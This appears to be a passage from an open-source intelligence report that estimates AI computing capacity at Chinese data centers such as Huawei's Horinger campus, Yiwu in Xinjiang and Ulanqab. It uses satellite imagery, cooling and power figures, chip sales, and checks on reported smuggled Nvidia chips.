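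The sales records are estimates that Epoch AI assembles from outside analysts. Its estimate for 2024 is about 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs. For 2025 it is 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, close to the figures from SemiAnalysis, which Epoch AI considers the most detailed. But the research firm Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each for 2025, and Bloomberg reported only about 300,000 910Cs. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000 Ascend chips of all types, perhaps because it counted only those made entirely in China. If Bernstein is right, buildings that opened in 2026 could well hold some 910Bs too.

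Performance estimates differ less. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gives about 300 petaflops for the 384-chip system in a 16-bit format, or 0.78 petaflops per chip. If the chip is twice as fast in 8-bit, as Epoch AI assumes, it is equivalent to 0.79 H100e, only 4% more than the study's figure. Published specifications for the 910B vary more, from about 0.28 to 0.40 H100e, but Horinger probably has few 910Bs.

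### Three zones and four AI buildings

Work at Horinger began with a ceremony on October 8, 2023. China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023) describes a 398-hectare site planned to hold more than a million servers. The server count can't be converted into a number of AI chips, because ordinary servers don't contain any.

Huawei has built nearly identical three-story buildings in the campus's West, South and North zones. Their cooling equipment differs, so an estimate based on floor area alone would miss likely differences in power use. In an image from August 18, 2026, one North building has only three cooling towers and several small chillers on its roof, and another has no discernible cooling equipment. Two buildings in the South zone have far more. Cottier and Bye concluded that the North buildings were unlikely to house powerful AI chips and left them out.

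The North buildings could be unfinished, although their cooling equipment hadn't changed for at least six months. Huawei was still adding cooling towers to building 4, in the South zone, long after the rest of the building was complete, so later images of the North roofs are worth checking.

That left four buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. The table combines that total with Epoch AI's dates and figures for each building. Each building's cooling-based capacity is calculated backward from the adjusted figure beside it.

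| Building | Zone | Starts operating | Cooling-based capacity | IT power at 76% occupancy | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 2025 | 55 MW | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 | South | May 2026 | 60 MW | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 | South | August 2026 | 110 MW | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | West | December 2026 (estimate) | 61 MW | 46 MW | 23,000 |
| Total | | | 286 MW | 216 MW | 104,000 |

Building 5 has nearly twice the capacity of each of the others, despite its similar shell.

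The start dates for the first three buildings come from images that show signs of operation, such as moving fans. The date for building 2 is an estimate. The local government announced that the building had made a "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, 2026, and Epoch AI added three months for fit-out.

Assuming a three-month fit-out has already led to one poor estimate at Horinger. In early September 2026, according to Globaia's copy of the data, Epoch AI still assumed that building 4 had started operating in July 2025, three months after structural completion. But an image from March 2026 shows newly added cooling towers, a crane over the building and no visible vapor. Epoch AI has since moved the start to May 2026, which cut the estimate for the whole campus at the end of 2025 from 46,000 H100e to 19,000.

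The September data also listed all four buildings as operating, with a total of 117,000 H100e and 242 MW. The current figure for operating buildings is 36,000 H100e lower. About 23,000 of the difference comes from moving building 2's start date from February to December 2026. The other 13,000 comes from a lower power estimate for the same four buildings.

### Why the directory lists 170 MW

The study's 286 MW is the IT power that the cooling plant could support in all four buildings, while the directory's 170 MW is the power in operation. To get the lower figure, Epoch AI multiplies 286 MW by 76%, the reported share of racks in use, which gives about 216 MW. It then subtracts the 46 MW in building 2, which isn't expected to operate until later this month. Using 286 MW as the campus's operating power would overstate it by about two-thirds.

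The occupancy rate covers the whole Horinger New Area, including other companies' data centers, so Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier. The share of racks in use can also differ from the share of power capacity in use, because AI racks draw far more power than ordinary ones. A data center with 76% of its racks filled could be using well under 76% of its power capacity if the operator fills the AI racks last.

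### About 113,000 chips

The 170 MW in operation would power about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Together they equal about 81,000 H100e, and Cottier and Bye give a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate is precise enough to place Horinger among China's larger AI data centers, but the interval is too wide to rank it against sites of similar size.

Cottier and Bye also compare the result with Huawei's sales. By the end of March 2026, about four months before building 5 was operating, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs. Horinger would have used 11% of them, or about 16% if 2025 sales were as low as Bernstein estimated. Either share is plausible for Huawei's flagship campus, but this is a loose check that would catch a tenfold overestimate and miss a twofold one. The share also matters for judging how far China is concentrating its chips.

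### Which assumption matters most

The next table shows how the 81,000 H100e figure changes when one assumption is varied at a time. The Nvidia rows use Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity per megawatt at sites with those chips: Alibaba's Zhangbei data center for the H20, a Meta site in Oregon for the H100 and the Norwegian site for the B200.

| Changed assumption | Operating H100e |
|---|---|
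| None | 81,000 |
| All chips are Nvidia H20s | 32,000 |
| All chips are Nvidia H100s | 117,000 |
| All chips are Nvidia B200s | 206,000 |
| 40% of capacity is in use | 43,000 |
| All capacity is in use | 107,000 |
| True cooling capacity is lower by a factor of 1.4 | 58,000 |
| True cooling capacity is higher by a factor of 1.4 | 113,000 |
| Shorter lag, building 1 has only 910Cs | 82,000 |
| Shorter lag, building 5 has Ascend 950s | 64,000 |

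The type of chip matters most by far. With the same power, B200s provide more than six times as many H100e as H20s, an Nvidia model weakened to comply with US export rules. The H20's figure is low partly because H100e is a unit better suited to training. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the H20 may be better than an H100 at running finished AI models for users.

At Horinger, however, the chip type is one of the safer assumptions, because Huawei owns the campus. Occupancy is probably the more serious problem. Rack use in three other western clusters was about as low as the 40% in the table, so that figure is not extreme. The error in the cooling model matters nearly as much as occupancy.

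The lag between chip sales and deployment usually has little effect on the campus estimate. With a shorter lag, building 1 would have only 910Cs, which would add about 1,000 H100e. With a longer lag, it would have more 910Bs, but the building supplies less than a quarter of the total, so even halving its output would lower the estimate by only 12%.

A short lag could matter more for building 5, which opened in August. Huawei was mass-producing a newer chip, the Ascend 950PR, in the first quarter of 2026, and some of those chips could have reached the building. Epoch AI rates the 950 series at about half an H100 in 8-bit operations, lower than the older 910C. If the 950PR draws as much power as Epoch AI assumes for its sister model, the 950DT, building 5 would have about 23,000 H100e instead of 40,000.

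### Compared with Colossus 2

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that SpaceX's site has 1,112,000 H100e and 946 MW of IT power. Horinger's 81,000 H100e is about 7% of the SpaceX site's H100e total. Even the top of Horinger's confidence interval would be only about 13%, so Horinger is much smaller despite the uncertainty over its chips and occupancy.

Colossus 2 has roughly fourteen times the computing capacity of Horinger because it has about 5.6 times as much IT power and its chips provide about 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt. If Horinger ran on B200s, it would have about 18% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

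The American figure is also much better documented. In a stock market filing, SpaceX described the site's first cluster as about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power." Epoch AI took this to mean the power of the AI servers and multiplied it by its IT overhead factor of 1.14 to get 239 MW. The filing also lists the later clusters, so Epoch AI didn't have to infer the number of chips from the cooling plant, though it used the plant as a check.

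Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, first with 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2. Horinger would have matched the world's largest AI data center two years earlier, in August 2024, when Google's Papillion site in Nebraska held the record with about 80,000 H100e. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since then.

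Cottier and Bye found only two sites in China likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: VNET's Ulanqab campus and a Huawei campus at Wuhu, in the east. They searched the major hubs, but a site outside them, or one with little public documentation, could be larger.

H100e measures theoretical performance, so the real gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 may be wider. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software much less mature than Nvidia's, so more of a Huawei chip's theoretical capacity probably goes unused. Huawei's large linked systems could recover some of the loss on jobs that need many chips to exchange data quickly.

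### Building 6 and a possible second phase

Building 6, in the South zone, was the only new building under construction in August 2026. Work on building 3, in the West zone, hadn't begun. Epoch AI expects building 6 to start operating in February 2028, which is the average of two estimates. One is based on earlier Horinger buildings, which took about two years from the start of the shell to near-full operation. The other is based on a similar building at Wuhu, which should take about 550 days.

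Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips from the Ascend 950 series. Epoch AI assumes they will be 950DTs and applies the same 76% occupancy rate, which leaves about 76,000 chips. The campus would then have 141,000 H100e and 351 MW. Its computing capacity would be less than 8% of the 1,824,000 H100e that Epoch AI projects for Colossus 2 a year earlier.

By these figures, building 6 would raise the campus's power by 62% but its computing capacity by only 36%. Epoch AI explains part of the difference. Huawei used smaller pieces of silicon in the 950 than in the 910C, probably because a larger share of them would be free of defects. The 950 can also perform 4-bit operations at twice its 8-bit rate, which the H100e figure doesn't count. But the projection implies about 1.8 kilowatts per 950DT, more than for the faster 910C. Faster memory might account for some of that, or the assumed power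 could be too high.

Huawei could also use a different chip. It plans to double performance with each of the next two generations. If the building opened late and Huawei filled it with next-generation chips, 76,000 of them would add about 76,000 H100e, twice the current projection.

One report says a second phase could expand the campus to as many as 50 buildings, but Epoch AI hasn't confirmed this. If each building held as many chips as the average of the first four AI buildings, Huawei would need about 1.8 million chips. That is more than the 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make for all customers in 2026. Production is currently limited by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packed beside an AI chip's processor. Huawei could therefore clear the land and put up the buildings years before it had enough chips to fill them.

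## Checking the 2025 reports of Nvidia chips in Xinjiang and Qinghai

Planning documents for data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai list more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, but outsiders know much less about the buildings meant to hold them. At Horinger, by contrast, analysts can see the buildings but have to infer what chips are inside.

### What Bloomberg found

In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* described these plans, drawing on investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. RCR Wireless, a trade publication, summarized the investigation in *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. It reported that local governments in the two regions approved 39 data center projects in the last quarter of 2024. The developers wanted H100s and H200s, which Nvidia could not sell to China without a US license. About 70% of the computing power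 was planned for a single compound in Xinjiang. By June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had secured tenders for AI computing services.

Bloomberg also sent a reporter, James Mayger, to Yiwu, a county in the Hami area of eastern Xinjiang. In a podcast transcript excerpted in Climateer Investing's *China's Got Big Plans for AI* (2025), Mayger describes a very hard-to-reach town in a river valley below snow-capped mountains. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* says that Bloomberg confirmed a data center construction site on the outskirts. Bloomberg asked eight data center operators in Yiwu for interviews, but all of them ignored the request, refused, or agreed and then cancelled.

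The documents are good evidence of what the developers said they would install, but much weaker evidence of what arrived, and they contain no explanation of how the companies would get the chips. The visit showed that construction was real, but a reporter outside a building site can't tell what will go into the racks. Bloomberg reported finding no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned chips or could do so, or that smaller numbers already in the country had gone to centralized sites.

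Satellite images could fill part of the gap, but mostly for the large compound. The other 30% of the chips, about 34,500, would average roughly 900 for each of the remaining 38 projects. Each project would need only about 1.3 MW of IT power, far below the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider detection reliable. An image search could therefore miss most of the planned sites, including those in Qinghai, even if they are real.

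### Is the large compound in Yiwu?

Accounts of the investigation differ on where the compound is. Tom's Hardware places it in Yiwu, describes it as state-owned and puts its share at around 80,500 chips. RCR Wireless, which says Bloomberg didn't name the compound, points to the regional government's April 2024 plan for a "converged computing center" in Urumqi, the regional capital.

Yiwu is almost certainly the right location for the compound. Bloomberg's article moves from the single compound to the construction in Yiwu, and its reporter went there to follow up the lead from the documents. The computing capacity planned there also roughly matches the compound's. According to Xinjiang Daily's Yu Jiangyan (于江艳, 2026), Yiwu has a 1,400-mu (93-hectare) computing zone, whose main building, the Tianshan Smart Valley Advanced Computing Cluster, has a planned capacity of more than 60,000 petaflops.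 In 16-bit operations, 80,500 H100s would supply about 80,000 petaflops. Capacity alone wouldn't identify Yiwu, though, because a computing park in Tuoli county, near the border with Kazakhstan, has 75,000 petaflops on file with the authorities, which is closer to the compound's figure.

### Could anyone get that many chips?

Bloomberg interviewed more than a dozen people who knew about US smuggling investigations or the Chinese black market. None had heard of the Xinjiang plan, and all doubted that a covert network could deliver so many chips, according to Investing.com's *China’s ambitious AI push faces supply roadblock in Nvidia chip haul* (2025). Two senior Biden administration officials thought that China had about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips in total, less than a third of the number the Yiwu compound alone would have needed.

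Nvidia's more practical objection, made to Bloomberg, was that asking for restricted chips online is a long way from building a working data center, which takes a lot of engineering support. Nvidia doesn't service or repair restricted products, and it argued that smuggled chips make little economic sense when Huawei's are available locally. The company has an obvious interest in playing down smuggling, but its point about repairs is fair, because some chips in a cluster of 80,500 would fail every week.

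The officials' figure now looks too low, because Epoch AI later estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. If that is roughly right, Yiwu would have needed about an eighth of the smuggled supply, which is a large share for one remote county but no longer an absurd one. It would have been harder to persuade so many separate smugglers and buyers to send their chips to the same place.

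### The power 80,500 chips would need

The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same rated power and peak speed, so the mix of the two doesn't affect the calculation. Using the Horinger conversion, each chip needs about 1.45 kW of IT power, including its share of the server and network, or 117 MW for 80,500 chips. The AI servers alone would draw about 103 MW, a reasonable lower figure if the site has little other equipment. Applying a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 to these two figures gives a total facility power of 124 to 164 MW.

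The equipment needed for this much power should be easy to see. Removing 113 to 129 MW of heat would take roughly 90 to 100 air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each. The site would also need a pair of 220 kV transformers or about three pairs at 110 kV. The region could easily supply the power. Guangming Daily's *以绿电驱动算力 以算力消纳绿电* (2026) reports that Hami's grid has more than 50 gigawatts of generating capacity.

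The building seems large enough for 117 MW. It covers 35,000 square meters, so the power density on a single floor would be 3.3 kilowatts per square meter. That is higher than in the announced design at Ajman and lower than in Koopmanschap and Barten's typical AI facility.

With all its planned chips, Yiwu would have ranked among the largest AI data centers in China even in late 2026. Its computing capacity would have nearly equaled the 81,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates for Horinger, while using about two-thirds as much power. It would have needed around half the IT power of VNET's Ulanqab campus, which Epoch AI estimates at 221 MW.

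### What Yiwu had by 2026

In July 2025, nine days after Bloomberg's report, the Chinese cooling company Envicool announced that the second phase of the Yiwu cluster was running. Envicool's *英维克高能效数据中心冷却方案落地新疆天山北麓* (2025) gives its size as 250 high-density racks and 7,000 petaflops, and says it would serve satellite imaging and energy exploration.

Chinese petaflop figures often omit the number format, but the rack count helps narrow it down here. An H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so 7,000 petaflops in that format would take more than 100,000 H100s, or over 400 per rack, which is physically impossible. In 16-bit it would take about 7,100 H100s, or 28 per rack, which fits three or four standard eight-chip servers. In 8-bit it would take half as many. The phase therefore probably needs between 5 and 14 MW, depending on the format and on whether the chips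 are Nvidia's or Huawei's.

Yu reports that at the end of January 2026 the zone had 17 computing companies and 7,500 petaflops in use, with another 14,500 petaflops still being connected. The table converts the petaflop figures into H100s, assuming they are all for 16-bit computation. If they are for 8-bit, the H100 numbers in the first three rows halve.

| Yiwu capacity | Petaflops | Equivalent in H100s | IT power with H100s |
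|---|---|---|---|
| In use, January 2026 | 7,500 | 7,600 | 11 MW |
| Being connected, January 2026 | 14,500 | 14,700 | 21 MW |
| Planned for the cluster | More than 60,000 | More than 60,000 | 88 MW |
| Large compound in Bloomberg's report | About 80,000 (calculated) | 80,500 | 117 MW |

On these figures, less than a tenth of the reported plan was in use about a year after the approvals. Equipment for another fifth or so was on site or on its way. Growth had been slow since the second phase opened, with at most 500 petaflops of capacity coming into use in six months.

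Local officials might not mention smuggled chips to a newspaper, but electricity statistics are harder to adjust to hide them. The county's annual bulletin, 伊吾县人民政府's *伊吾县2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026), puts total electricity use in 2025 at 4.87 billion kilowatt-hours, up 16.4%, or about 690 million, from the year before. Running 80,500 H100s at full load for a year would take 1.1 to 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours at the PUE of just under 1.2 that Envicool claims. Even if nothing else in this coal-mining county had used more power, the full cluster could have run at full load for only about seven months.

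A smaller category in the same bulletin may be more informative. Electricity use by "general industrial and commercial" customers rose 44% to 188 million kilowatt-hours, an average of 21 MW. The bulletin doesn't specify where it counts data centers. If they belong here, together they averaged at most 21 MW, and the increase of 57 million kilowatt-hours is about what a phase of this size would use if it opened in the middle of the year. If they count as large industrial users, that category is too big for their use to stand out.

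Investment in Yiwu also appears too small for 80,500 chips. Six electronics and information projects there received 1.17 billion yuan of outside investment in 2025. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips* mentions a project in Hubei province that would deploy 128 H200 servers for 307 million yuan, or about 300,000 yuan per chip. At that price, 80,500 chips would cost 24 billion yuan, and the 2025 investment would buy about 3,900. This check is looser than the electricity one because tenants may have leased equipment or paid for it elsewhere, but it would take a great deal of leasing to account for a twentyfold difference.

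These figures don't rule out a large expansion later in 2026. In May, Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) described hundreds of servers running in a 200-square-meter room at the cluster. The planned 80,500 chips would fill about 10,000 eight-chip servers, though reporters may have seen only one room of several. Paruq Yehya, who heads a local digital development bureau, told Xinhua that companies had been visiting almost daily since March and that three clients were competing for one company's capacity. The official also said equipment had arrived before the staff to run it. Yiwu could therefore have more chips installed than its figures for capacity in use suggest.

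### Which chips are in the racks

No public source seems to identify the chips installed at Yiwu. Envicool's announcement doesn't name them. Xinhua says that Huawei and other Chinese AI chips are in large-scale use across the northwest, but its example is a cluster in Gansu.

In late 2025, after the developers had filed their plans, the Chinese government ordered new state-funded data centers to use domestic chips, according to DeepLearning.AI's *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, which cites Reuters. If the Yiwu compound is state-owned, the order would probably cover any new phase, but it would not cover a phase that was already running in July 2025.

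Nvidia's chips have meanwhile become easier to buy legally. Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would allow exports of the H200. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of them, and that Washington had approved up to 100,000 for each company. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the chips outside the mainland but said they could use them in Hong Kong. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* notes that engineers on the mainland can still use those chips over a network. Companies that can do this have less reason to put H200s in a desert county with few trained staff.

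Documents that mention American hardware without naming a model also call for caution, because "Nvidia" in a Xinjiang tender needn't refer to an H100. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates security threats, found references to American and Taiwanese technology in 2024 and 2025 Xinjiang government documents on data center projects. One contract covers processors, graphics cards and facial recognition equipment for monitoring students at a vocational school, and its chips fall below the threshold for export controls on AI chips. C4ADS considers this a serious gap in the controls because the equipment is used to surveil Uyghurs and other minorities.

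This evidence does not support a single answer. Some of the 7,500 petaflops in use could well come from smuggled H100s, as the developers originally intended, while most capacity added in 2026 is more likely to come from Chinese chips.

### The Urumqi tender

Reuters, like Bloomberg, found large orders for Nvidia chips in Xinjiang. In December 2025, it reported on more than 100 tenders and academic papers that mention the H200. Most of the buyers were universities and institutes that wanted a handful of chips. By far the largest order in the report came from the company Urumqi Jiangsuan. Its tender of June 6, 2025 describes a 20,000-petaflop hub with more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 RTX 4090s (gaming graphics cards that can also run AI models) and 4,500 servers with Huawei's Ascend 910C.

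The hardware's total computing power doesn't match the headline figure. If each Huawei server holds eight chips, the servers alone would provide about 28,000 petaflops in 16-bit. If 4,500 is the number of Huawei chips rather than servers, the whole hub would provide only about 13,000 to 15,000 petaflops. The tender may mix number formats or count some equipment for a later phase.

An image could help decide between these readings. The hub would need roughly 30 MW of IT power for 4,500 Huawei chips, but nearly 80 MW for 4,500 eight-chip servers. That difference is larger than the usual error in a cooling estimate, so counting the finished cooling equipment should distinguish the two, if the builders installed everything in the tender. The H200s would account for only about 12 MW in either case, and if the buyer replaced them all with Huawei chips, the change would fall within the margin of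 error.

Reuters also found a 1.86-billion-yuan project in Burqin county, in northern Xinjiang, with 1,000 servers that use Chinese chips and 100 that use Nvidia H100s or H200s. The developers unveiled it in October 2024, so it may be one of Bloomberg's 39. A project like this could appear on a list of Nvidia data centers even though about nine-tenths of its servers use Chinese chips.

### Construction elsewhere since 2025

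According to Yu, the largest computing site in Xinjiang by reported capacity is a cloud computing park in Karamay, an oil city that began attracting data centers long before the AI boom. The park's capacity passed 20,000 petaflops by the end of 2025. If Yiwu had been running 80,500 H100s at the time, it would have had about four times that capacity.

Filings can far exceed what has been built. In early 2026, Tuoli's computing park had 22 companies, but only 12,500 of the 75,000 petaflops on file were in operation. Officials expected to reach 30,000 by the end of the year. If the developers in Bloomberg's documents built at the same rate, about one in six of their chips would have been running a year or so later. The ratio is at best a rough guide, because it comes from a single county with only two years of history.

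One of Tuoli's projects broke ground on January 19, 2026, with a budget of 2.2 billion yuan for 16,000 petaflops, according to Seetao's *Xinjiang Tacheng Intelligent Computing Center starts construction* (2026). At the Hubei price, enough H200s for that capacity would cost about 4.9 billion yuan if the figure is in 16-bit and 2.4 billion if it is in 8-bit, excluding buildings. The project must therefore use cheaper chips, leave some of the hardware out of the budget, or have its capacity stated in a format that gives a larger number.

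Larger plans are at an earlier stage. In January 2026 Centrin Data signed an agreement with the city of Changji, near Urumqi, for a park costing 31.4 billion yuan. Seetao's *Xinjiang Changji signs a large zero carbon computing power order* (2026) gives its area as more than 1,500 acres, or about 600 hectares. But Chinese land is normally measured in mu, which translation software often renders as "acres". Since 1,500 mu is only 100 hectares, the cleared site could be either size.

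In June 2026, the government of Chongqing, in southwestern China, backed building a computing base in Xinjiang. Its plan, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (重庆市人民政府办公厅, 2026), describes a cluster on the scale of 10,000 chips as "ultra-large". A single compound with 80,500 chips would be far larger.

The main project to watch in Qinghai is Turing Town, which the server maker H3C is developing. Huanqiu's *从绿电到“绿算”* calls it the province's largest investment in green computing so far and gives an expected capacity of 20,000 petaflops in 2026. At 16-bit precision, that would take 29 MW with H100s or 40 MW with Ascend 910Cs. A data center of either size should be visible in satellite images, unless H3C spreads the capacity over several small sites. H3C describes the project as a cluster that includes research, training and start-up space, so some of the new buildings may hold no servers.

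### Images that would test the Yiwu plan

No one appears to have published a satellite analysis of Yiwu as of early December 2026. Cottier and Bye searched for Chinese sites as large as Horinger, but they concentrated on the major hubs, which don't include Yiwu. Its absence from their results is therefore weak evidence that it has no site that large.

The first step would be to examine a series of free Sentinel-2 images from mid-2024 onward. The main building covers about 350 pixels, enough to date when its site was cleared and its roof was built. The same images would show whether work has begun on the rest of the 93-hectare zone. If the main building is still the only sizable one, the search for cooling equipment can be limited to its roof and surroundings.

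The next step would be a new 30-centimeter image. The zone covers just under one square kilometer, so a 25-square-kilometer minimum order would be enough, at about $750 before any surcharge. Recognizing the equipment would be harder. Envicool's main units at Yiwu send heat to outdoor evaporative condensers, which probably look more like small cooling towers than air-cooled chillers. Later phases may use another design, so the table converts each level of IT power into both types. The evaporative figures use the cooling tower formula from Barth and colleagues and allow 25% for compressor heat.

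| IT power | Air-cooled chillers (24 fans) | Area of evaporative units | What it would match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 MW | 5–13 | 60–160 m² | Capacity in use in January 2026 |
| 16–44 MW | 14–38 | 170–470 m² | The above plus the equipment then being connected |
| 103–117 MW | 89–101 | 1,090–1,230 m² | All 80,500 planned Nvidia chips |

The estimates for evaporative units could be off by half or more at a single building. But the plan would need several times as much cooling as the middle row, so the analyst should still be able to tell them apart in the image. Envicool describes Yiwu as above 3,000 meters, which seems high for a site near a town in a river valley, so the analyst should also check the site's elevation on a free terrain map. Above 3,000 meters, the air is about 30% thinner than at sea level, and each fan removes less heat.

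Winter images will be less useful than they were at Horinger. Envicool's condensers run without water in the cold months to avoid ice, so they would give off no vapor even if every server were running. Colored ghosting around the fans would still show that they were turning. A single night image from HotSat-2 would cover the entire zone and might show how much of the cooling plant is warm.

A substation is a useful check if the analyst can tell what it serves. Yiwu generated about a billion kilowatt-hours of wind power in 2025 and more than four times as much from thermal plants, so some of the substations in the county connect power stations to the grid. A 220 kV line that ends at the computing zone would be much better evidence than a large substation a few kilometers away.

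If the cooling plant can support only 20 or 30 MW, the 80,500 chips aren't there, even if documents list them. A plant that can support more than 100 MW would be much harder to interpret, because supplying Yiwu's planned 60,000 petaflops with Ascend 910Cs would take about 77,000 chips and 121 MW, almost the same as the Nvidia plan. The two would look alike in satellite images and in the county's electricity statistics. Telling them apart would require a contract award that specifies the chips, a photograph from inside the halls, or a tenant's description of the hardware it rents.

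## Comparing announced and visible capacity by region

More than half of China's planned data center projects are now in the north and northwest, although far fewer data centers operate there than around the eastern cities, according to the research firm BloombergNEF, as reported in The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026). Adding up announced projects in a western province will therefore give a much larger total than adding up the data centers already running.

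### Four columns

A simple regional record puts each project, or each part of a project, in one of four columns:

1. Announced: an agreement, filing or press report names a company and a place, but no image shows earthworks.
2. Under construction: an image shows cleared land, and the final roof is missing.
3. Structurally complete: the roof is finished, but there is no sign of running servers.
4. Operating: there is evidence that servers are running, or enough time has passed for fit-out.

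Each megawatt is counted in only one column, so the analyst often has to split a campus between columns. At Huawei's Horinger campus, 170 MW is operating and the 46 MW in building 2 is structurally complete. Epoch AI projects a total of 351 MW for early 2028, which leaves about 135 MW under construction in building 6. The rumored second phase is listed in the first column without a figure.

Every entry also needs a date, a source and the original unit, because conversions from petaflops or yuan may need correcting later. Totals depend on which boundary is used. The official Horinger cluster includes a park in Ulanqab, so its total covers more than one for Horinger New Area.

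Local statements about what is "in operation" need checking against images. Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) reports that the first phase of VNET's cluster in Ulanqab has been running since October 2024. But Epoch AI found no finished roof on the campus in February 2025. The report may refer to an earlier VNET building elsewhere in the city. An analyst who copied the date without checking would have listed a construction site as operating.

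### Ulanqab

Ulanqab has overtaken Zhangjiakou as China's largest base for AI computing, according to Caixin Global. In January 2024, China Daily reported 31 data centers there (*31 data centers settle in 'Grassland Cloud Valley'*). By the end of 2025 the city had attracted 84 projects worth more than 500 billion yuan. Zhang (2026), in *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes*, reports 109 signed projects worth more than 700 billion yuan by late October 2026, all in the Chahar high-tech zone on the edge of the city.

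Far fewer projects are visible than have been signed. The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape* says that a visitor driving through the zone can see more than 30 data centers. Officials count another 22 projects under construction, with nearly 30,000 workers. The two counts total a little over 50, about half the number of signed projects. The comparison is rough, since several agreements may cover phases of one campus and a driver can't see everything, but it suggests that construction hasn't started on a large share of the signed projects.

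Rack counts help fill the last two columns. According to Zhang, Ulanqab has 720,000 installed racks, of which 460,000 are in operation. Chinese statistics usually count "standard racks" of 2.5 kilowatts each. If these are standard racks, Ulanqab has about 1,800 MW of IT power built and 1,150 MW operating. The 650 MW that is built but not operating belongs in the third column.

Electricity use supports that reading. Xinhua says the city's computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and should use 9 billion in 2026. Caixin Global reports that it used 4 billion in the first half of 2026, which leaves 5 billion for the second half, an average of about 1,130 MW. At a PUE of 1.2, around 940 MW of that would reach the servers and network equipment, or 82% of the estimated operating capacity. That load is high but plausible, though the 9 billion figure is only a forecast.

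The same statistics suggest that the halls filled up in the first half of 2026. Caixin Global's growth rate implies that data services used about 2.2 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2025. If both sources count the same customers, that leaves roughly 2.1 billion for the second half, so use was flat through 2025 and then nearly doubled in the next six months. This fits the evidence from VNET's accounts that buildings finished in late 2025 got most of their servers in the new year.

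### Envision's Galaxy Campus

Envision, a renewable energy company, opened its Galaxy Campus in Ulanqab on August 6, 2026. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts (GW), a 120,000-square-meter facility and room for a million AI chips. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) says Envision expects at least a million petaflops of computing power.

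These figures are consistent as a design. At 1.5 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and network, a million chips would need 1.5 to 1.8 GW of IT power. But the figures can't describe what was running in August. A million chips is two-thirds of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make for all its customers this year. The whole city had 190,000 petaflops in late October, less than a fifth of the capacity Envision plans for this campus.

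The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* notes that Envision hasn't named the chips, the customers or how much power the campus draws today. The record should therefore list the building as structurally complete, the 2 GW as announced and the operating capacity as unknown.

The building's size also makes it doubtful that the 2 GW refers to this facility alone. Spread over 120,000 square meters, 2 GW would come to almost 17 kilowatts per square meter, more than three times the density Koopmanschap and Barten consider typical of an AI facility. At the typical density, the building would have a capacity of about 600 MW. However, Envision claims up to ten times the usual computing output per square meter, so a denser design is possible.

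A 30-centimeter image would narrow this down considerably. If the campus uses air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each, 200 MW of IT power would require about 170 chillers and the full plan more than 1,200, so even a rough count would distinguish the two.

### DeepSeek and Z.AI

The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek reportedly plans a site of about 1 GW in Ulanqab, though the evidence is weaker than for Envision. In early August, DeepSeek advertised for a data center engineer in the city, but China Daily's sources said the company and the local authorities were still talking and hadn't committed to a project. DeepSeek was leasing a limited amount of equipment from local providers. A month later, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) described the data center as under construction, with at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips planned.

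Both accounts could be right if work began in between, but both rely on unnamed people. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the site, which could start partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. The site belongs in the first column until someone publishes an image of the earthworks.

The 160,000 chips on order would also use much less than a gigawatt. At 1.8 kW per 950DT, the figure implied by Epoch AI's projection for Horinger, they would need 288 MW of IT power. If the gigawatt is total facility power, the site could support 710 to 830 MW of IT power, and the order would use at most about 40% of that. The chips would equal about 80,000 H100e, nearly the same as Huawei's Horinger campus has now. Listing the site as "1 GW" without the chip count would make it look several times larger than the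 known order.

Z.AI, another developer, has reportedly finished a 1 GW data center that uses only Chinese chips, but its location is unclear. Neither Chang's *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (2026) nor 凤凰网科技's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, gives a location. The Star places the site only in the north and northwest, an area that covers several provinces.

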